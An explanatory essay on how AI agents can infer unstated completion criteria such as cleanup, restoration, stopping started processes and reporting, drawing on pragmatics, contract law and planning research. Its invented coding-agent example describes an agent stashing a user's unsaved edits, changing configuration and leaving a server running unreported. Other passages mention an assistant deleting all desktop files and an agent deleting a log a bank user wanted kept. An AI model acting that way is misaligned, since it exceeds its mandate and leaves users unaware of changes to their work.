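# Inferring unstated completion criteria when an AI is delegated a task

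## What counts as finishing a delegated task?

When people delegate a task, they describe the result they want, but the description nearly always leaves out some of what they expect. Somebody who asks for a drink from the fridge also expects the fridge to be closed afterwards, and somebody who asks for a bug fix expects no stray test files in the project. Human helpers usually infer these expectations. People now also delegate whole tasks in a house or on a computer to AI systems, which can do exactly what was requested and still leave the job in a state that people wouldn't consider finished.

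In law and economics, the *principal* is the person or organisation that delegates a task, and the *agent* does the work. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, says in its definition *Agent and Principal* that the agreement between them may be express or implied, and that the principal has the right to control how the agent works. An AI agent is a system that acts in a home, a computer or a simulation to carry out a task.

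Economists worry mainly about agents with motives of their own. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), discusses this "principal-agent problem" and says that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although their designers may still give them an imperfect or incomplete objective. A robot with no interests of its own will still leave the fridge door open if nothing in its objective concerns the door.

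Agency law has a rule for which acts an instruction authorizes beyond those it states. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a chapter of a free law textbook, quotes it from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of US law. An agent may do whatever the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, and also acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand them. For example, an agent told to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the way, but may not sell the principal's house. The rule covers only what an agent is allowed to do, so it lets a helper shut the fridge but doesn't settle whether a helper who leaves it open has failed.

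### Two examples

In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, Bachner and Gamliel (2025) give planning software a household task. A robot must take a beer from the fridge, open it and put it on the table, where a bottle opener lies at the start. The formal goal requires only that the beer be open and on the table. It doesn't include closing the fridge, so the standard planners' shortest plans leave the fridge door open.

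The same problem can arise in software. In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing date test, a short program that checks whether a project handles dates correctly. To find the fault, the agent writes a debugging script, starts a local server to watch the application run, and changes the time zone in a configuration file so that the test fails every time. The user was partway through other work, so the agent sets aside their unsaved edits to get a clean copy of the code. It then finds the bug and corrects one line, and the test passes.

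At that moment the agent has reached the *stated goal*, which is what the principal explicitly asked for. The *completion criteria* are all the conditions that must hold before the principal would accept the task as done. An *unstated condition* is a completion criterion that the principal did not include in the request. Few users would accept the task as done here, because although the date test passes, their work has vanished from the editor and a server is running without their knowledge.

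Here is what should be true at the end of each task.

| | Robot and beer | Coding agent and date test |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | The beer is open and on the table | The date test passes because the code is now right |
| Residue | The bottle cap is in the bin | The debugging script is gone |
| Restoration | The fridge is closed; the opener is back on the table | The configuration value is what it was; the user's unsaved edits are back in place |
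| Things started | Nothing to end, as the robot switched nothing on | The local server has stopped |
| Knock-on effects | No foam from the bottle is left on the table | Other tests still pass; the documentation matches the new behaviour |
| Report | The person knows of anything left undone, such as a cap that rolled under the fridge | The user knows what the agent changed and what it could not put back |

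It is easy to miss that none of the plans Bachner and Gamliel list includes putting the opener down again, not even the one that includes closing the fridge.

Some principals do write such conditions down. Software teams that use Scrum, a popular way of organising development work, agree on a "Definition of Done", which *The Definition of Done Commitment* defines as a formal description of the state the product must be in before the team can deliver it. Builders have had an equivalent for decades. *Cleaning Up* (1984), a contract clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government purchasing, requires the contractor to keep the site free of accumulated waste throughout the work, remove rubbish, tools and scaffolding before completing it, and leave the area clean and orderly to the contracting officer's satisfaction. A separate FAR rule, *Cleaning up*, requires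 officials to include the clause in fixed-price construction contracts above a certain value but lets them omit it from smaller ones. The owner of a small building presumably still expects the scaffolding to be removed when the contract omits the clause.

### Kinds of unstated final condition

*Residue* is anything the agent created or left running for the task that the principal does not want afterwards. In *The First Law of Robotics*, an early paper on safe planning, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagine a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steam roller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. For software, the definition of done in SE-ML's *Cleanup & Hygiene*, a guide for teams that work with coding agents, includes removing common residue such as temporary files, debugging print statements, commented-out code and unused imports.

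Something counts as residue only if the agent made or brought it and the principal does not want it. The government's building clause similarly requires the contractor to remove materials that are not government property. A coding agent described in *KISS Sorcar* (2026) must likewise delete every temporary file it created in one particular folder before it may declare success, and it must not delete files it did not create.

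*Restoration* means returning things to their earlier state if the agent changed them only to do the task. Weld and Etzioni's examples are closing drawers, hanging up phones, returning utensils to their place and re-compressing files that a program had to unpack. Restoring something takes more information than removing residue. An agent can remove a script if it knows that it wrote the script, but to restore a time-zone value it must know the earlier value, so it needs to record that value before overwriting it.

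Restoration also needs a *reference state*, the state of the world against which to judge the agent's changes. Weld and Etzioni use the state at the time the agent receives its command. They do not require an agent to clean up after others, so if the fridge is already open when the request comes, a robot has no duty under their rule to close it. The word "only" in the definition matters because a change may turn out to be part of the task. If the wrong time zone turns out to have been the bug, the new value is the fix, and restoring the old one would undo the task.

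The agent must also end anything it started that keeps running, such as an oven it turned on to warm a plate, a tap, a background process, or a server it rented by the hour. These count as residue too, but they waste more the longer they run, whereas a forgotten script is no more annoying after a week than after a day. A forgotten rented server adds charges every hour, and someone checking the project's files may find no trace of it.

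Knock-on effects are changes that the work itself caused elsewhere. In an example from Weld and Etzioni, wiping a countertop can push crumbs onto a clean floor. In the date example, some other test may have relied on the old, faulty behaviour, and a page of documentation may still describe it. Returning to the reference state wouldn't correct that page, because it was accurate when the user made the request and became wrong when the behaviour changed. To finish the task properly, the agent has to update the page.

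The last kind of condition is a report of what remains. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, recommends that an assistant planning irreversible steps consider documenting clearly what it did and outlining how to reverse it. A report is also useful after smaller tasks. If an agent lacks permission to stop the server, or the robot can't reach the bottle cap, telling the principal is the closest it can come to finishing. A report could matter a great deal for the user's unsaved edits, since a user who doesn't know the agent set them aside may think they are lost.

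All these conditions concern *side effects*, which are changes the agent causes that aren't part of the stated goal. The term has a longer history in AI safety, usually as "negative side effects". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains that a designer who specifies an objective for only one task "implicitly expresses indifference" to the rest of the environment. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, and stresses that they can happen even when the objective agrees with the user's goals. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept going, smearing them around the house.

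Side effects include more than residue. The broken vase is a side effect but not residue, because the agent didn't create the vase and can't restore it by sweeping up the pieces. Some side effects are welcome, or at least harmless. The beer robot leaves one fewer bottle in the fridge, and nobody wants it to put the bottle back.

### Problems that look similar

Unstated requirements go far beyond cleanup. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents on requirements that users expect but never state, in four categories: implicit reasoning, catastrophic risk, privacy and security, and accessibility. In one example, a user asks an agent to forward an email thread to a new vendor and assumes it will first remove internal remarks about pricing. None of the four categories is specifically about cleanup. An agent could be good at guessing what to remove from an email and bad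 at stopping its servers, or the reverse, so its score is at most indirect evidence about whether it finishes tasks.

An ambiguous or incomplete request is a different problem from an unstated completion criterion. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, studied how people phrase requests to robots. They break each manipulation into an action, an object and a destination, and measure what share of these a request covers. "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away" involves two manipulations and therefore six components. It covers four, because it gives no destination for either object. The robot has to work out where they go before it can do even what was explicitly asked. The request "take the cup out of the top drawer and put it in the sink" makes the job clear but still leaves open whether the drawer should be shut afterwards.

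Tidying can itself be the ambiguous part of a task. In an example from OpenAI, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files, misreading the stated goal. A case from *TaskGround* (2026), a study of household tasks, is harder to classify. Someone about to make a sandwich and "sip some water" asks a robot to get the area ready. A clean cup is an unstated condition of success. But the robot didn't dirty the cup, so washing it is part of getting the area ready rather than cleaning up after the robot's own work.

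Rules about how the agent does the work apply during the task, while final conditions apply at the end. The government's building clause requires the contractor both to keep waste from piling up during the job and to leave the site clean afterwards. A builder who lets waste pile up for a month and then clears it away has broken the first requirement and met the second. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also use both sorts in their marking. An examiner can verify "parental controls are on" after the task, but "check the backup before deleting any file" is a rule about order, and inspecting the final state alone cannot show whether the agent followed it.

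The robot benchmark *γ-Scape* (2026) also separates final-state conditions from process conditions, and it has few unstated ones. Closing a cupboard or putting displaced objects back counts towards success only when the request says so. The benchmark does require the robot to let go of an object it has placed. This keeps the scoring simple, but a robot can pass after leaving doors open if the request didn't say to close them.

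Safety prohibitions are stricter than the criteria discussed so far. Weld and Etzioni distinguish the two as "dont-disturb" and "restore" conditions. A dont-disturb condition, such as never deleting a file without a backup, must hold after every step and overrides the principal's order, so an agent that can free disk space only by deleting files that have no backup should refuse. A restore condition must hold only when the plan is complete, and the agent may leave it unmet if the stated goal requires that. An agent that deletes a protected file and recreates it perfectly before finishing has satisfied "restore" but violated "dont-disturb". Shutting the fridge is a restore condition, so the robot should still bring the beer if the door sticks.

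Finally, an agent may stop too soon. If the robot brings the bottle unopened, or the date test still fails, the agent hasn't met the stated goal, and anyone can see this by comparing the result with the request. But the request doesn't mention closing the fridge, so a test of the stated goal alone will pass an agent that leaves it open or misses some other unstated requirement.

### A hard case: the log file

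Suppose the coding agent also kept a log of every test it ran and the result. Two users make the same request and get identical log files. One is a hobbyist who regards the file as clutter. The other works at a bank and wants to keep it, because colleagues may ask in six months why the date handling changed.

The distinctions above do narrow the question. The request isn't ambiguous, because both users mean the same test and the same repair. The agent has reached the stated goal and broken no rule about method. If the bank has a standing order never to destroy records, a prohibition settles the matter there, but without such an order what is left is a plain final condition on which two reasonable principals disagree. By the definition of residue, the log is residue for the hobbyist and isn't residue for the bank. Nothing inside the file decides it. Deleting it at the bank would be *over-reach*,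 acting on a supposed unstated condition that the principal does not hold. Tomašev and colleagues list "subjectivity" among the properties of a delegated task, meaning how far success is a matter of preference and not of fact. The log suggests that one task can be mixed in this respect, since whether the date test passes is a fact and whether the log should survive is a preference. (Whether the agent should then delete, keep or ask is a further decision.)

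The SE-ML guide addresses the same difficulty with failing tests, which an overeager agent might delete as clutter. It treats them as diagnostic signals, so it forbids removing them without explicit authorisation.

A related problem provides some evidence of how hard the judgement is. *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 735 verified cases in which developers had removed logging code, the lines in a program that write to a log. Only 20 of these involved temporary or test diagnostics, the kind of leftover that an agent cleaning up after itself would look for. Developers far more often removed logging while simplifying the program (227 cases) or because product requirements had changed (128), and in smaller numbers to cut noise, save resources or protect sensitive information. When coding agents were given the source code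 and a description of the removal task, between 11.1% and 19.6% of their outputs removed the same logging code as the developer had and left unrelated code alone.

That is a harsh standard, since the same developer might have accepted a different removal. The agents were also explicitly asked to remove logging, so the figure measures how well they judged what to remove, not whether they clean up unprompted. Still, commit messages and developers' discussions improved the match more than anything else the researchers tried, which fits the idea that the answer comes from the people and only partly from the code. In 59 of the 735 cases, the researchers themselves could not reliably tell why the developer had removed the logging, even with the code from before and after the change and any discussion of it.

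## Why do people leave conditions unsaid, and how do listeners recover them?

People leave conditions out of a request partly to save effort and partly because they can't state them all. In *Literal meaning*, Searle (1978) imagines ordering a hamburger, medium rare, with ketchup and mustard. The waiter brings it encased in a cubic yard of solid plastic. The customer never ruled out plastic, yet nobody would say that the waiter had carried out the order. Adding "no plastic" wouldn't make the order complete, because the kitchen could still send out a hamburger a mile wide, another of Searle's examples. Searle argues that the assumptions behind an order have no fixed number, and that any sentence spelling one out depends on further assumptions.

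Some philosophers think that a sentence has a meaning independent of context, and they dispute Searle's larger conclusion. The dispute matters little to a helper, since the customer will send the hamburger back whichever view is right. But the customer can complain that the kitchen didn't deliver what they ordered, whereas someone whose robot brings a beer and leaves the fridge open got what they ordered and has a separate complaint. So Searle's example shows that nobody can write a complete list of conditions, but it doesn't show that closing the fridge is part of what "bring me a beer" means.

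In Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, someone asks another person to show the children a game, and that person teaches them to gamble with dice. The first person objects that they didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of ruling out dice when making the request, and clearly expects the answer no. A person can therefore hold a condition without ever having thought about it, and so without having decided to leave it unsaid.

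Wittgenstein didn't regard leaving conditions unsaid as a defect in ordinary language. He thought an explanation has to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, "not every one that I can imagine", and that an instruction as loose as "Stand roughly here" may work perfectly. By this standard, how much a principal needs to say depends on the listener. Most babysitters who are asked to teach children a game don't need to be warned against gambling with dice. But users often don't know which mistakes a coding agent would make, so they can't tell what to warn it about.

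In *The Dark Matter of Pragmatics*, a survey of how people use language to communicate, Levinson (2024) attributes much of what speakers leave unsaid to the slowness of speech. People can produce at most seven or eight syllables a second. For English that comes to about 96 bits a second, and the actual rate, measured across many languages, is nearer 39. Listeners are much faster, and can easily follow a recording of fast speech at three times its original speed. It is therefore more efficient for speakers to say little and let listeners work out the rest.

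Slowness can't be the whole explanation, though. At Levinson's top rate, the user with the failing date test could have recited all the unstated conditions in about six seconds. But when the user made the request, there was no script, server or altered time zone to mention.

Speakers also leave things unsaid because they can add them later if needed. Levinson cites a maxim that the conversation analysts Sacks and Schegloff formulated in 1979, "oversuppose and undertell". The speaker assumes that the listener knows who or what they mean, and adds more only if the listener seems lost. For example, a speaker might say "Ben", then "Ben Wallace", then "the man in the apartment upstairs". This works well between people who can see each other's faces, but if an agent works alone for an hour, the user may not learn of a misunderstanding until they see the finished result.

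### How a listener fills the gap

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice gives the best-known account of how listeners recover what speakers leave out. He treats conversation as a joint effort in which people expect each other to contribute what the exchange needs at that stage. He calls this the cooperative principle and adds more specific maxims, such as being relevant and giving as much information as the exchange requires but no more.

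A listener who assumes that the speaker is cooperating can work out more than the literal meaning. In one of Grice's examples, someone says that a friend who works in a bank likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener looks for a reason to mention prison, and may conclude that the friend is likely to give in to temptation. Grice calls this suggestion a conversational implicature. Requests can work the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example "Could you close the door?", which people usually answer by closing the door.

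Someone who mentions prison usually intends the listener to draw a conclusion, but someone who says "Bring me a beer" may not be thinking about the fridge door at all, so there may be no hidden message to find. Grice's theory still helps, because he saw talk as one kind of rational cooperation and illustrated his maxims with examples that involve no talk. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Someone mixing a cake doesn't want an oven cloth yet, but may want one later. Helpers should also make clear what they are contributing. Once two people are working on the car together, neither expects the other to "just shove off".

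In the screws example, handing over two screws when four are needed is too few, and six is too many. Similarly, a robot sent to fetch a beer does too little if it leaves the fridge open and too much if it also rearranges the shelves.

Grice once thought that these expectations might rest on something like a contract between the people involved, but decided that the idea fitted too many exchanges badly, such as quarrels and letters. It fits delegated work better, but Grice doesn't explain how the helper knows that the right number is four when nobody has mentioned a number.

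Levinson argues that listeners assume the normal case. He reduces Grice's maxims to three rules of thumb. The second is that a simple description suggests a normal situation, so listeners who hear "She opened the door" assume that she turned the handle and pushed. The third is that an unusual description suggests an unusual situation, so listeners suspect that something unusual happened if the speaker says instead that she "caused the door to open". By the second rule, a plain request to fetch a beer from the fridge is a request to fetch it in the normal way, which includes closing the fridge.

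The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* points out that Levinson's presumed meanings seem to belong to the hearer, who derives them from assumptions about how people talk, whereas Grice's were what the speaker intended. Levinson's version fits the fridge example better, because the listener can reach the right answer even if the speaker had no intention about the door.

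However, Levinson's first rule, that what isn't said isn't meant, creates a difficulty. If someone says they ate some of the cookies, listeners conclude that they didn't eat all of them. Applied to the beer, this rule seems to contradict the second one, because it implies that a principal who didn't ask for a closed fridge doesn't want one. Worse, in *Presumptive Meanings*, a review of Levinson's earlier book of the same name, Green reports that inferences from the first rule take priority when the two conflict.

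Green's examples suggest that listeners infer that something unmentioned is absent only when there are obvious alternatives to what the speaker said. The examples use a small world of toy blocks that contains only cones, pyramids and cubes, in red or blue. A listener told that there is a blue pyramid on the red cube can consider what else the speaker might have said, and conclude that there is no cone or red pyramid on it. A request for a beer doesn't bring to mind a similar list of finishing steps that the speaker could have mentioned.

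A principal can create such a list, though. Suppose the user tells the coding agent to fix the date test, then delete the debugging script and stop the server. Because the user has named some leftovers but not the log of test results, the omission starts to look like a decision to keep the log. The agent therefore has more reason to leave it alone than if the user had said nothing about leftovers.

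### Why guessing the goal isn't enough

A helper could work out what the principal is trying to achieve and then do whatever serves that aim. Levinson describes this as one of the two main theories of how listeners recognise what a speaker wants, but has several doubts about it, including that listeners have no obvious point at which to stop looking for further aims. In a recorded phone call, someone asks whether a friend is going to Bertrand's party, and the friend correctly takes this as a hint and offers a lift. The friend could go on to ask why the caller wants to go to the party, and then the reason for that.

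Unstated final conditions add another problem, because they often don't follow from the purpose of the request. Someone might ask for a beer because they are thirsty or because a guest has just arrived, but neither reason explains why they want the fridge closed afterward. They want it closed because they also want the milk to stay cold, and they wanted that before they thought of having a beer. A helper who thinks only about that purpose, however well they understand it, will miss much of the cleanup and restoration the person expects.

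*Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977), by the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson, covers such cases better. It proposes that people store knowledge of familiar situations as scripts, standard sequences of events with roles, props, starting conditions and results. In the restaurant script, a customer enters, orders, eats, pays and leaves. If a story mentions only that someone ordered chicken, paid and left, readers assume the person ate the chicken because the script includes eating. A script for fetching a drink would include closing the fridge, and a helper could follow it without working out why people close it. Schank and Abelson separately describe "preservation goals", which are goals of keeping people and property in good condition. Keeping the milk cold is one of these.

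Scripts have two weaknesses as a guide to completion criteria. First, they describe what people usually do, which may not be what the principal wants. Many programmers leave debugging files behind, and an agent that had learned the usual sequence from them would do the same. Second, scripts cover only familiar events. People close the fridge nearly every time they use it, but there may be no standard sequence for setting aside a stranger's unsaved edits, changing the stranger's time zone and then reversing both.

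Levinson's other theory of recognition is similar. It holds that people build up a huge network of associations between forms of words, contexts and actions, and current language models show how much such a network can do. Levinson doubts that people work this way, since they need far less experience than the models do and make very few errors, but doesn't claim to know what they do instead. Outside a few well-studied patterns such as "some" and "all", Levinson writes, linguists don't really understand how listeners pick the intended inference from all the possible ones in a fraction of a second.

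### The officious bystander

English judges have a practical test for a similar problem, deciding whether a contract contains a term that the parties never wrote down. In one case, Shirlaw had a ten-year contract as managing director of Southern Foundries, an iron-casting company. Another company took over Southern Foundries, changed its constitution so that the new owners could dismiss any director, and dismissed Shirlaw. Nothing written in his contract forbade this.

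In *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries (1926) Ltd* (1939), Lord Justice MacKinnon imagined an officious bystander who interrupts two sides negotiating a contract and suggests adding an express term. If both would have silenced the bystander with an irritated "Oh, of course!", the term was too obvious to need stating, and the court can treat it as part of the contract. MacKinnon thought both sides would have said this about a promise not to remove Shirlaw from the company's board. Shirlaw won, and the House of Lords upheld his £12,000 award.

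The test also applies to delegated tasks. When the user asks for the date test to pass, a bystander says, "Shouldn't the agent put your time zone back afterwards?" The user says of course it should. When the bystander asks whether the agent should delete the log of test results, the hobbyist may say yes, but the bank employee will say no. An agent that doesn't know which of them it is working for therefore can't treat deletion as obvious.

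The bystander also solves a problem in Wittgenstein's example. The person who asked for a game hadn't thought of dice, so they had no instruction about dice in mind. But if a bystander had asked, "You don't mean gambling, do you?", they would have known the answer at once.

MacKinnon meant the test to be strict, and complained that lawyers too often asked courts to add terms on vague grounds. MacKinnon said that a judge who added only terms that passed the test could never be wrong. An agent that follows it should therefore add few conditions that the principal dislikes, but is likely to miss some subtler ones. The agent can still go wrong, because no real bystander asks the principal, so it has to predict the answer.

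The UK Supreme Court set out further limits in *Marks and Spencer Plc v BNP Paribas Securities Services Trust Company* (2015). A tenant had paid rent in advance and ended the lease early. It sought a refund for the unused part, which the lease didn't provide for, and lost. Lord Neuberger said judges shouldn't add a term to a detailed commercial contract merely because the parties would have agreed to it if somebody had suggested it. The same caution is useful in a kitchen. Many people would say yes if asked whether the robot should also wipe the fridge shelves, but they wouldn't call the job unfinished if it didn't.

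Neuberger also quoted a warning that the bystander's question needs very careful wording. Almost everyone, including the bank employee, would answer "of course" to "Should the agent clean up after itself?", and an agent could take that as permission to delete the log. The same person would answer differently if asked "Should the agent delete the record of which tests it ran?", so the question has to name the specific action the agent would take.

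Sometimes people agree that something is missing but could fill the gap in several ways. In *Trollope and Colls*, a 1973 building case that the 2015 judgment cites, the court refused to add a term because at least four different ones were possible. The outdated documentation page in the date example is similar. If asked whether somebody should deal with it, the user would say "of course", but the agent still wouldn't know whether to rewrite the page, delete it, or add a note about the change.

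The legal test differs from what an agent needs in one important respect. Neuberger said judges should consider what reasonable people in the parties' position would have answered, and needn't prove what the actual parties intended. That makes sense for a court, because by the time of the trial each side has an interest in remembering the bargain in its own favour. But an agent serves a particular person. If it knows that this person likes the opener left on the counter, it should leave it there, even if most reasonable people would want it in a drawer.

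The law also gives some support to the earlier point about lists. Judges presume against adding terms, and under *Philips Electronique* (1995), also cited in the 2015 judgment, that presumption is stronger when the contract is in writing and looks complete. A two-line request to an agent is very unlike such a contract. The more fully a principal describes the desired end state, the more weight an agent should give to what the description omits.

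Experienced judges can disagree about what silence implies, even when they have months to decide, written arguments and two earlier judgments to draw on. In the UK Supreme Court's *Barton and others v Morris and another* (2023), a company had agreed orally to pay Barton £1.2 million if Barton introduced a buyer who paid £6.5 million for a London property. Barton found a buyer, but the final price was lower, and the two sides had never said what should happen in that case. According to the case note *Implied terms and commission agreements*, the Court of Appeal had awarded Barton £435,000 for the work. Three Supreme Court judges decided that Barton should get nothing, and the other two would have allowed the £435,000.

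### What silence adds: a worked example

Grice and Levinson describe several pressures on a speaker but don't explain how to weigh them against each other. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016) argue in *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference* that Gricean theories in general have this gap, so they can't predict which interpretation people will prefer when two principles conflict, as Levinson's first two rules did over the fridge door. Mathematics gives a way to calculate how much a listener can infer from what the speaker left unsaid.

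The usual mathematical version is the Rational Speech Acts model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. It has a speaker who chooses words with the listener in mind, and a listener who reasons backwards from the words to what the speaker wants. Let $w$ be what the principal wants and $u$ what they say. The speaker's probability of choosing $u$ is

$$S(u \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,(\log L_0(w \mid u) - \mathrm{cost}(u))\big)$$

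Here $L_0(w \mid u)$ is the probability that a literal-minded listener would assign to $w$ after hearing $u$. The cost is the effort of saying it, and $\alpha$ measures how consistently the speaker picks the best option. The real listener then combines the speaker's choice with $P(w)$, the probability they gave to $w$ before hearing anything:

$$L(w \mid u) \propto P(w)\,S(u \mid w)$$

Suppose the principal asks for a beer and can say nothing about the fridge door, add "close it", or add "leave it open". Silence costs nothing and each addition costs 1. Set $\alpha$ to 1. Suppose also that before the request, the listener is 95% sure that the principal wants the door closed. (All these numbers are invented for the example.)

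With $\alpha = 1$, the weight of each option is $L_0$ multiplied by $e^{-\mathrm{cost}}$. A literal-minded listener who hears nothing about the door still assigns a probability of 0.95 to the principal wanting it closed. Silence therefore has a weight of 0.95 for a principal who wants the door closed and 0.05 for one who wants it open. An explicit instruction makes the listener certain, but its cost of 1 reduces the weight to $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.

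| What the principal says about the door | Weight if they want it closed | Weight if they want it open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| "Close it" | 0.37 | 0 |
| "Leave it open" | 0 | 0.37 |
| Probability of saying nothing | 0.95 / 1.32 = 0.72 | 0.05 / 0.42 = 0.12 |

A principal who wants the door closed is therefore about six times as likely to say nothing about it as one who wants it open. The listener multiplies each probability of silence by the earlier expectation, which gives 0.95 × 0.72 = 0.684 for closed and 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.006 for open. The principal's silence raises the probability that they want the door closed from 0.95 to 0.684 / 0.690, or about 0.99.

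Now suppose the listener initially gave each possibility a probability of 0.5. Both kinds of principal would stay silent equally often, about 58% of the time, so silence would leave the probability at 0.5. If the listener had started at 0.3, silence would lower the probability to about 0.23. In this model, silence strengthens whichever expectation the listener already has but can't create one. An agent that is evenly split on whether to delete the log will still be evenly split after noticing that the user didn't mention it.

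The effort of speaking has only a small effect on the listener's confidence. If the effort of each addition is set at 3 instead of 1, a listener who started at 0.95 ends at 0.97, because a principal who finds it that hard to add anything might keep quiet whatever they wanted. If adding a few words takes no effort, the listener ends at 0.995. In both cases the listener had nearly all of that confidence at the start, and the model doesn't explain the initial 0.95, which has to come from scripts, past experience, or knowledge of the particular household.

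Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly as the model assumes. Psychologists have found that speakers often give too much or too little information, which seems to be a problem for any theory of rational speakers. A talk abstract reproduced in the blog post *grices strength* (2017) argues that experiments and analyses of real language still fit speakers who weigh informativeness against effort, and listeners who combine what they hear with their earlier beliefs. However, the speakers in that work were giving more detail than necessary when picking out objects, not delegating tasks, so it is at best indirect support for using the model on unstated conditions.

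### When the principal's silence means nothing

The rise from 0.95 to 0.99 depends on the principal having thought about the door and decided not to mention it. Wittgenstein's speaker hadn't thought about dice, and most people who ask for a beer probably aren't thinking about the fridge. If the principal never thought about the door, they would have said nothing about it whatever they wanted, so their silence is not evidence of what they wanted and the listener's estimate should stay at 0.95. If there is an even chance that they considered it, the same calculation gives about 0.97.

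This hardly matters for the fridge, since 0.95 is enough to justify closing it. It matters more when the agent is less sure to begin with. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants an old backup deleted. If it treats the user's silence as a deliberate choice, its estimate will rise to about 77%, which may exceed its threshold for acting. But if the user has forgotten that the backup exists, their silence isn't evidence of what they want.

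The model also assumes that the speaker and the listener start with the same expectations. When they don't, the reasoning makes the listener more confident of the wrong answer. For example, a guest whose household always leaves the bottle opener on the counter might ask for a beer in a household that keeps it in a drawer. The guest doesn't say where the opener should go because the counter seems obvious to them. A robot that knows only the drawer household takes this silence as evidence for the drawer, and its confidence that the guest wants the opener there rises from 0.95 to 0.99.

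The same thing can happen between cultures, and there is little research on how often. Levinson writes that linguists have systematic information about language use for perhaps 5% of the world's languages, and that most theories in the field come from Western philosophy. Several researchers have argued that Grice's maxims don't hold everywhere. Levinson replies that some of these criticisms are mistaken, because the maxims are assumptions people use to draw inferences, not rules everyone obeys, but he knows of no studies that have tested the question properly. The answer may not matter much for an agent, because even if people everywhere infer the normal case from a simple request, they disagree about what is normal, for example in a kitchen.

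Levinson describes a disaster in which listeners took the absence of a word as evidence. In 1990, Avianca Flight 052 was approaching New York low on fuel, and air traffic control put it into three holding patterns. The co-pilot repeatedly said that the plane needed priority and was running out of fuel, but the crew never used the word "emergency", the fixed expression for requesting immediate landing rights, so the controllers assumed that the situation wasn't critical. The plane crashed and 73 people died. The controllers' inference would have been reasonable if the crew had shared their understanding of the difference between "priority" and "emergency". A user is in a similar position to the crew if they don't know that a coding agent treats "fix this" and "fix this and clean up" as different requests, though usually much less is at stake.

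In the date example, the user couldn't have mentioned most of the conditions because they didn't know the agent would start a server or change the time zone. Some users also haven't yet worked out part of what they want from the task itself. A model of how people choose their words can't help here, because the user never chose whether to state these conditions. The officious bystander test works better, provided the bystander knows what the agent has done. The user could easily answer "It moved your unsaved edits out of the way. Should it put them back?", but only the agent can know that the question needs to be asked.

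## How can cleaning up and putting things back be written as a goal?

An agent's developers can write general rules in advance, such as "close whatever you opened", to cover things the user can't mention, such as a server the agent hasn't started yet. Researchers have tried since at least 1994 to make such rules exact enough for a machine to follow. Some add conditions to the goal, and others subtract points from the agent's score when it changes something.

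### Why a planner leaves the fridge open

A classical planner is a program that takes a description of the world, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Bachner and Gamliel gave the beer task to two planners, and each produced a seven-step plan. In one, the robot walks to the fridge, opens it, takes the beer, walks to the table, picks up the opener, opens the bottle and puts it down. In the other, the robot picks up the opener first.

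Both planners could have closed the fridge, because closing it was one of their available actions. But the goal didn't mention the door, no later step required it to be closed, and there was no penalty for leaving it open, so closing it would only have made the plan longer. The planners solved the problem as specified, so a better planner would also have left the door open.

A language model's plan for the same task had eight steps, because it had the robot close the fridge right after taking the beer. When Bachner and Gamliel gave the planners a small reward for ending with the fridge closed, they also produced eight-step plans. So the planners' goal had lacked only that condition, which the language model had supplied.

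This was a small student project that tested the closed fridge on a single task. It reports that the reward changed the plan's length by less than 5%, which can't be right if the plan grew from seven steps to eight, but the explanation of why the planners left the door open doesn't depend on that figure. A reward for a closed fridge also doesn't cover the bottle opener, so somebody would have to write another reward for that, and more for the tap and the oven.

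### One rule for every door

Weld and Etzioni wanted rules that would cover many objects and many requests at once. Their dont-disturb conditions must hold after every step, and their restore conditions only at the end. To define them, let $W_0$ be the description of the world when the agent receives its command, $W_j$ the description after step $j$, and $W_n$ the description at the end. Let $C$ be a condition with a blank in it, such as "$x$ is closed", and let $\theta$ fill the blank with a particular thing, such as the fridge. A plan satisfies dont-disturb($C$) if, for every step $j$ and every $\theta$,

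$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta$$

The symbol $\models$ means that what stands on the left guarantees what stands on the right. A plan for the goal $G$ satisfies restore($C$) if, for every $\theta$,

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } (W_n \models C\theta \ \text{ or } \ G \models \neg C\theta)$$

Anything closed at the start must be closed at the end, unless the goal implies that it's open. This rule covers every door and drawer in the house, whatever the request, and doesn't require the robot to close a drawer that was open at the start.

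The same form can cover residue, because a condition can be negative. If the rule is to restore "file $f$ does not exist", the coding agent must delete its debugging script. The form can even cover the outdated documentation page, if the fact to restore is that the page describes the code correctly. The rule's effect therefore depends on which facts somebody chose to write down. Because a passing date test doesn't imply that a log exists, the rule about files also requires the agent to delete the log of test results, which would be over-reach at the bank.

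Weld and Etzioni's planner works in two phases. In the first, it plans how to fulfill the request and ignores tidiness, but it must respect every dont-disturb condition. Before adding a step, it checks whether the step would violate one. If so, it looks for a way to prevent the harm, such as backing up a file before deleting it, and rejects the step if it finds none.

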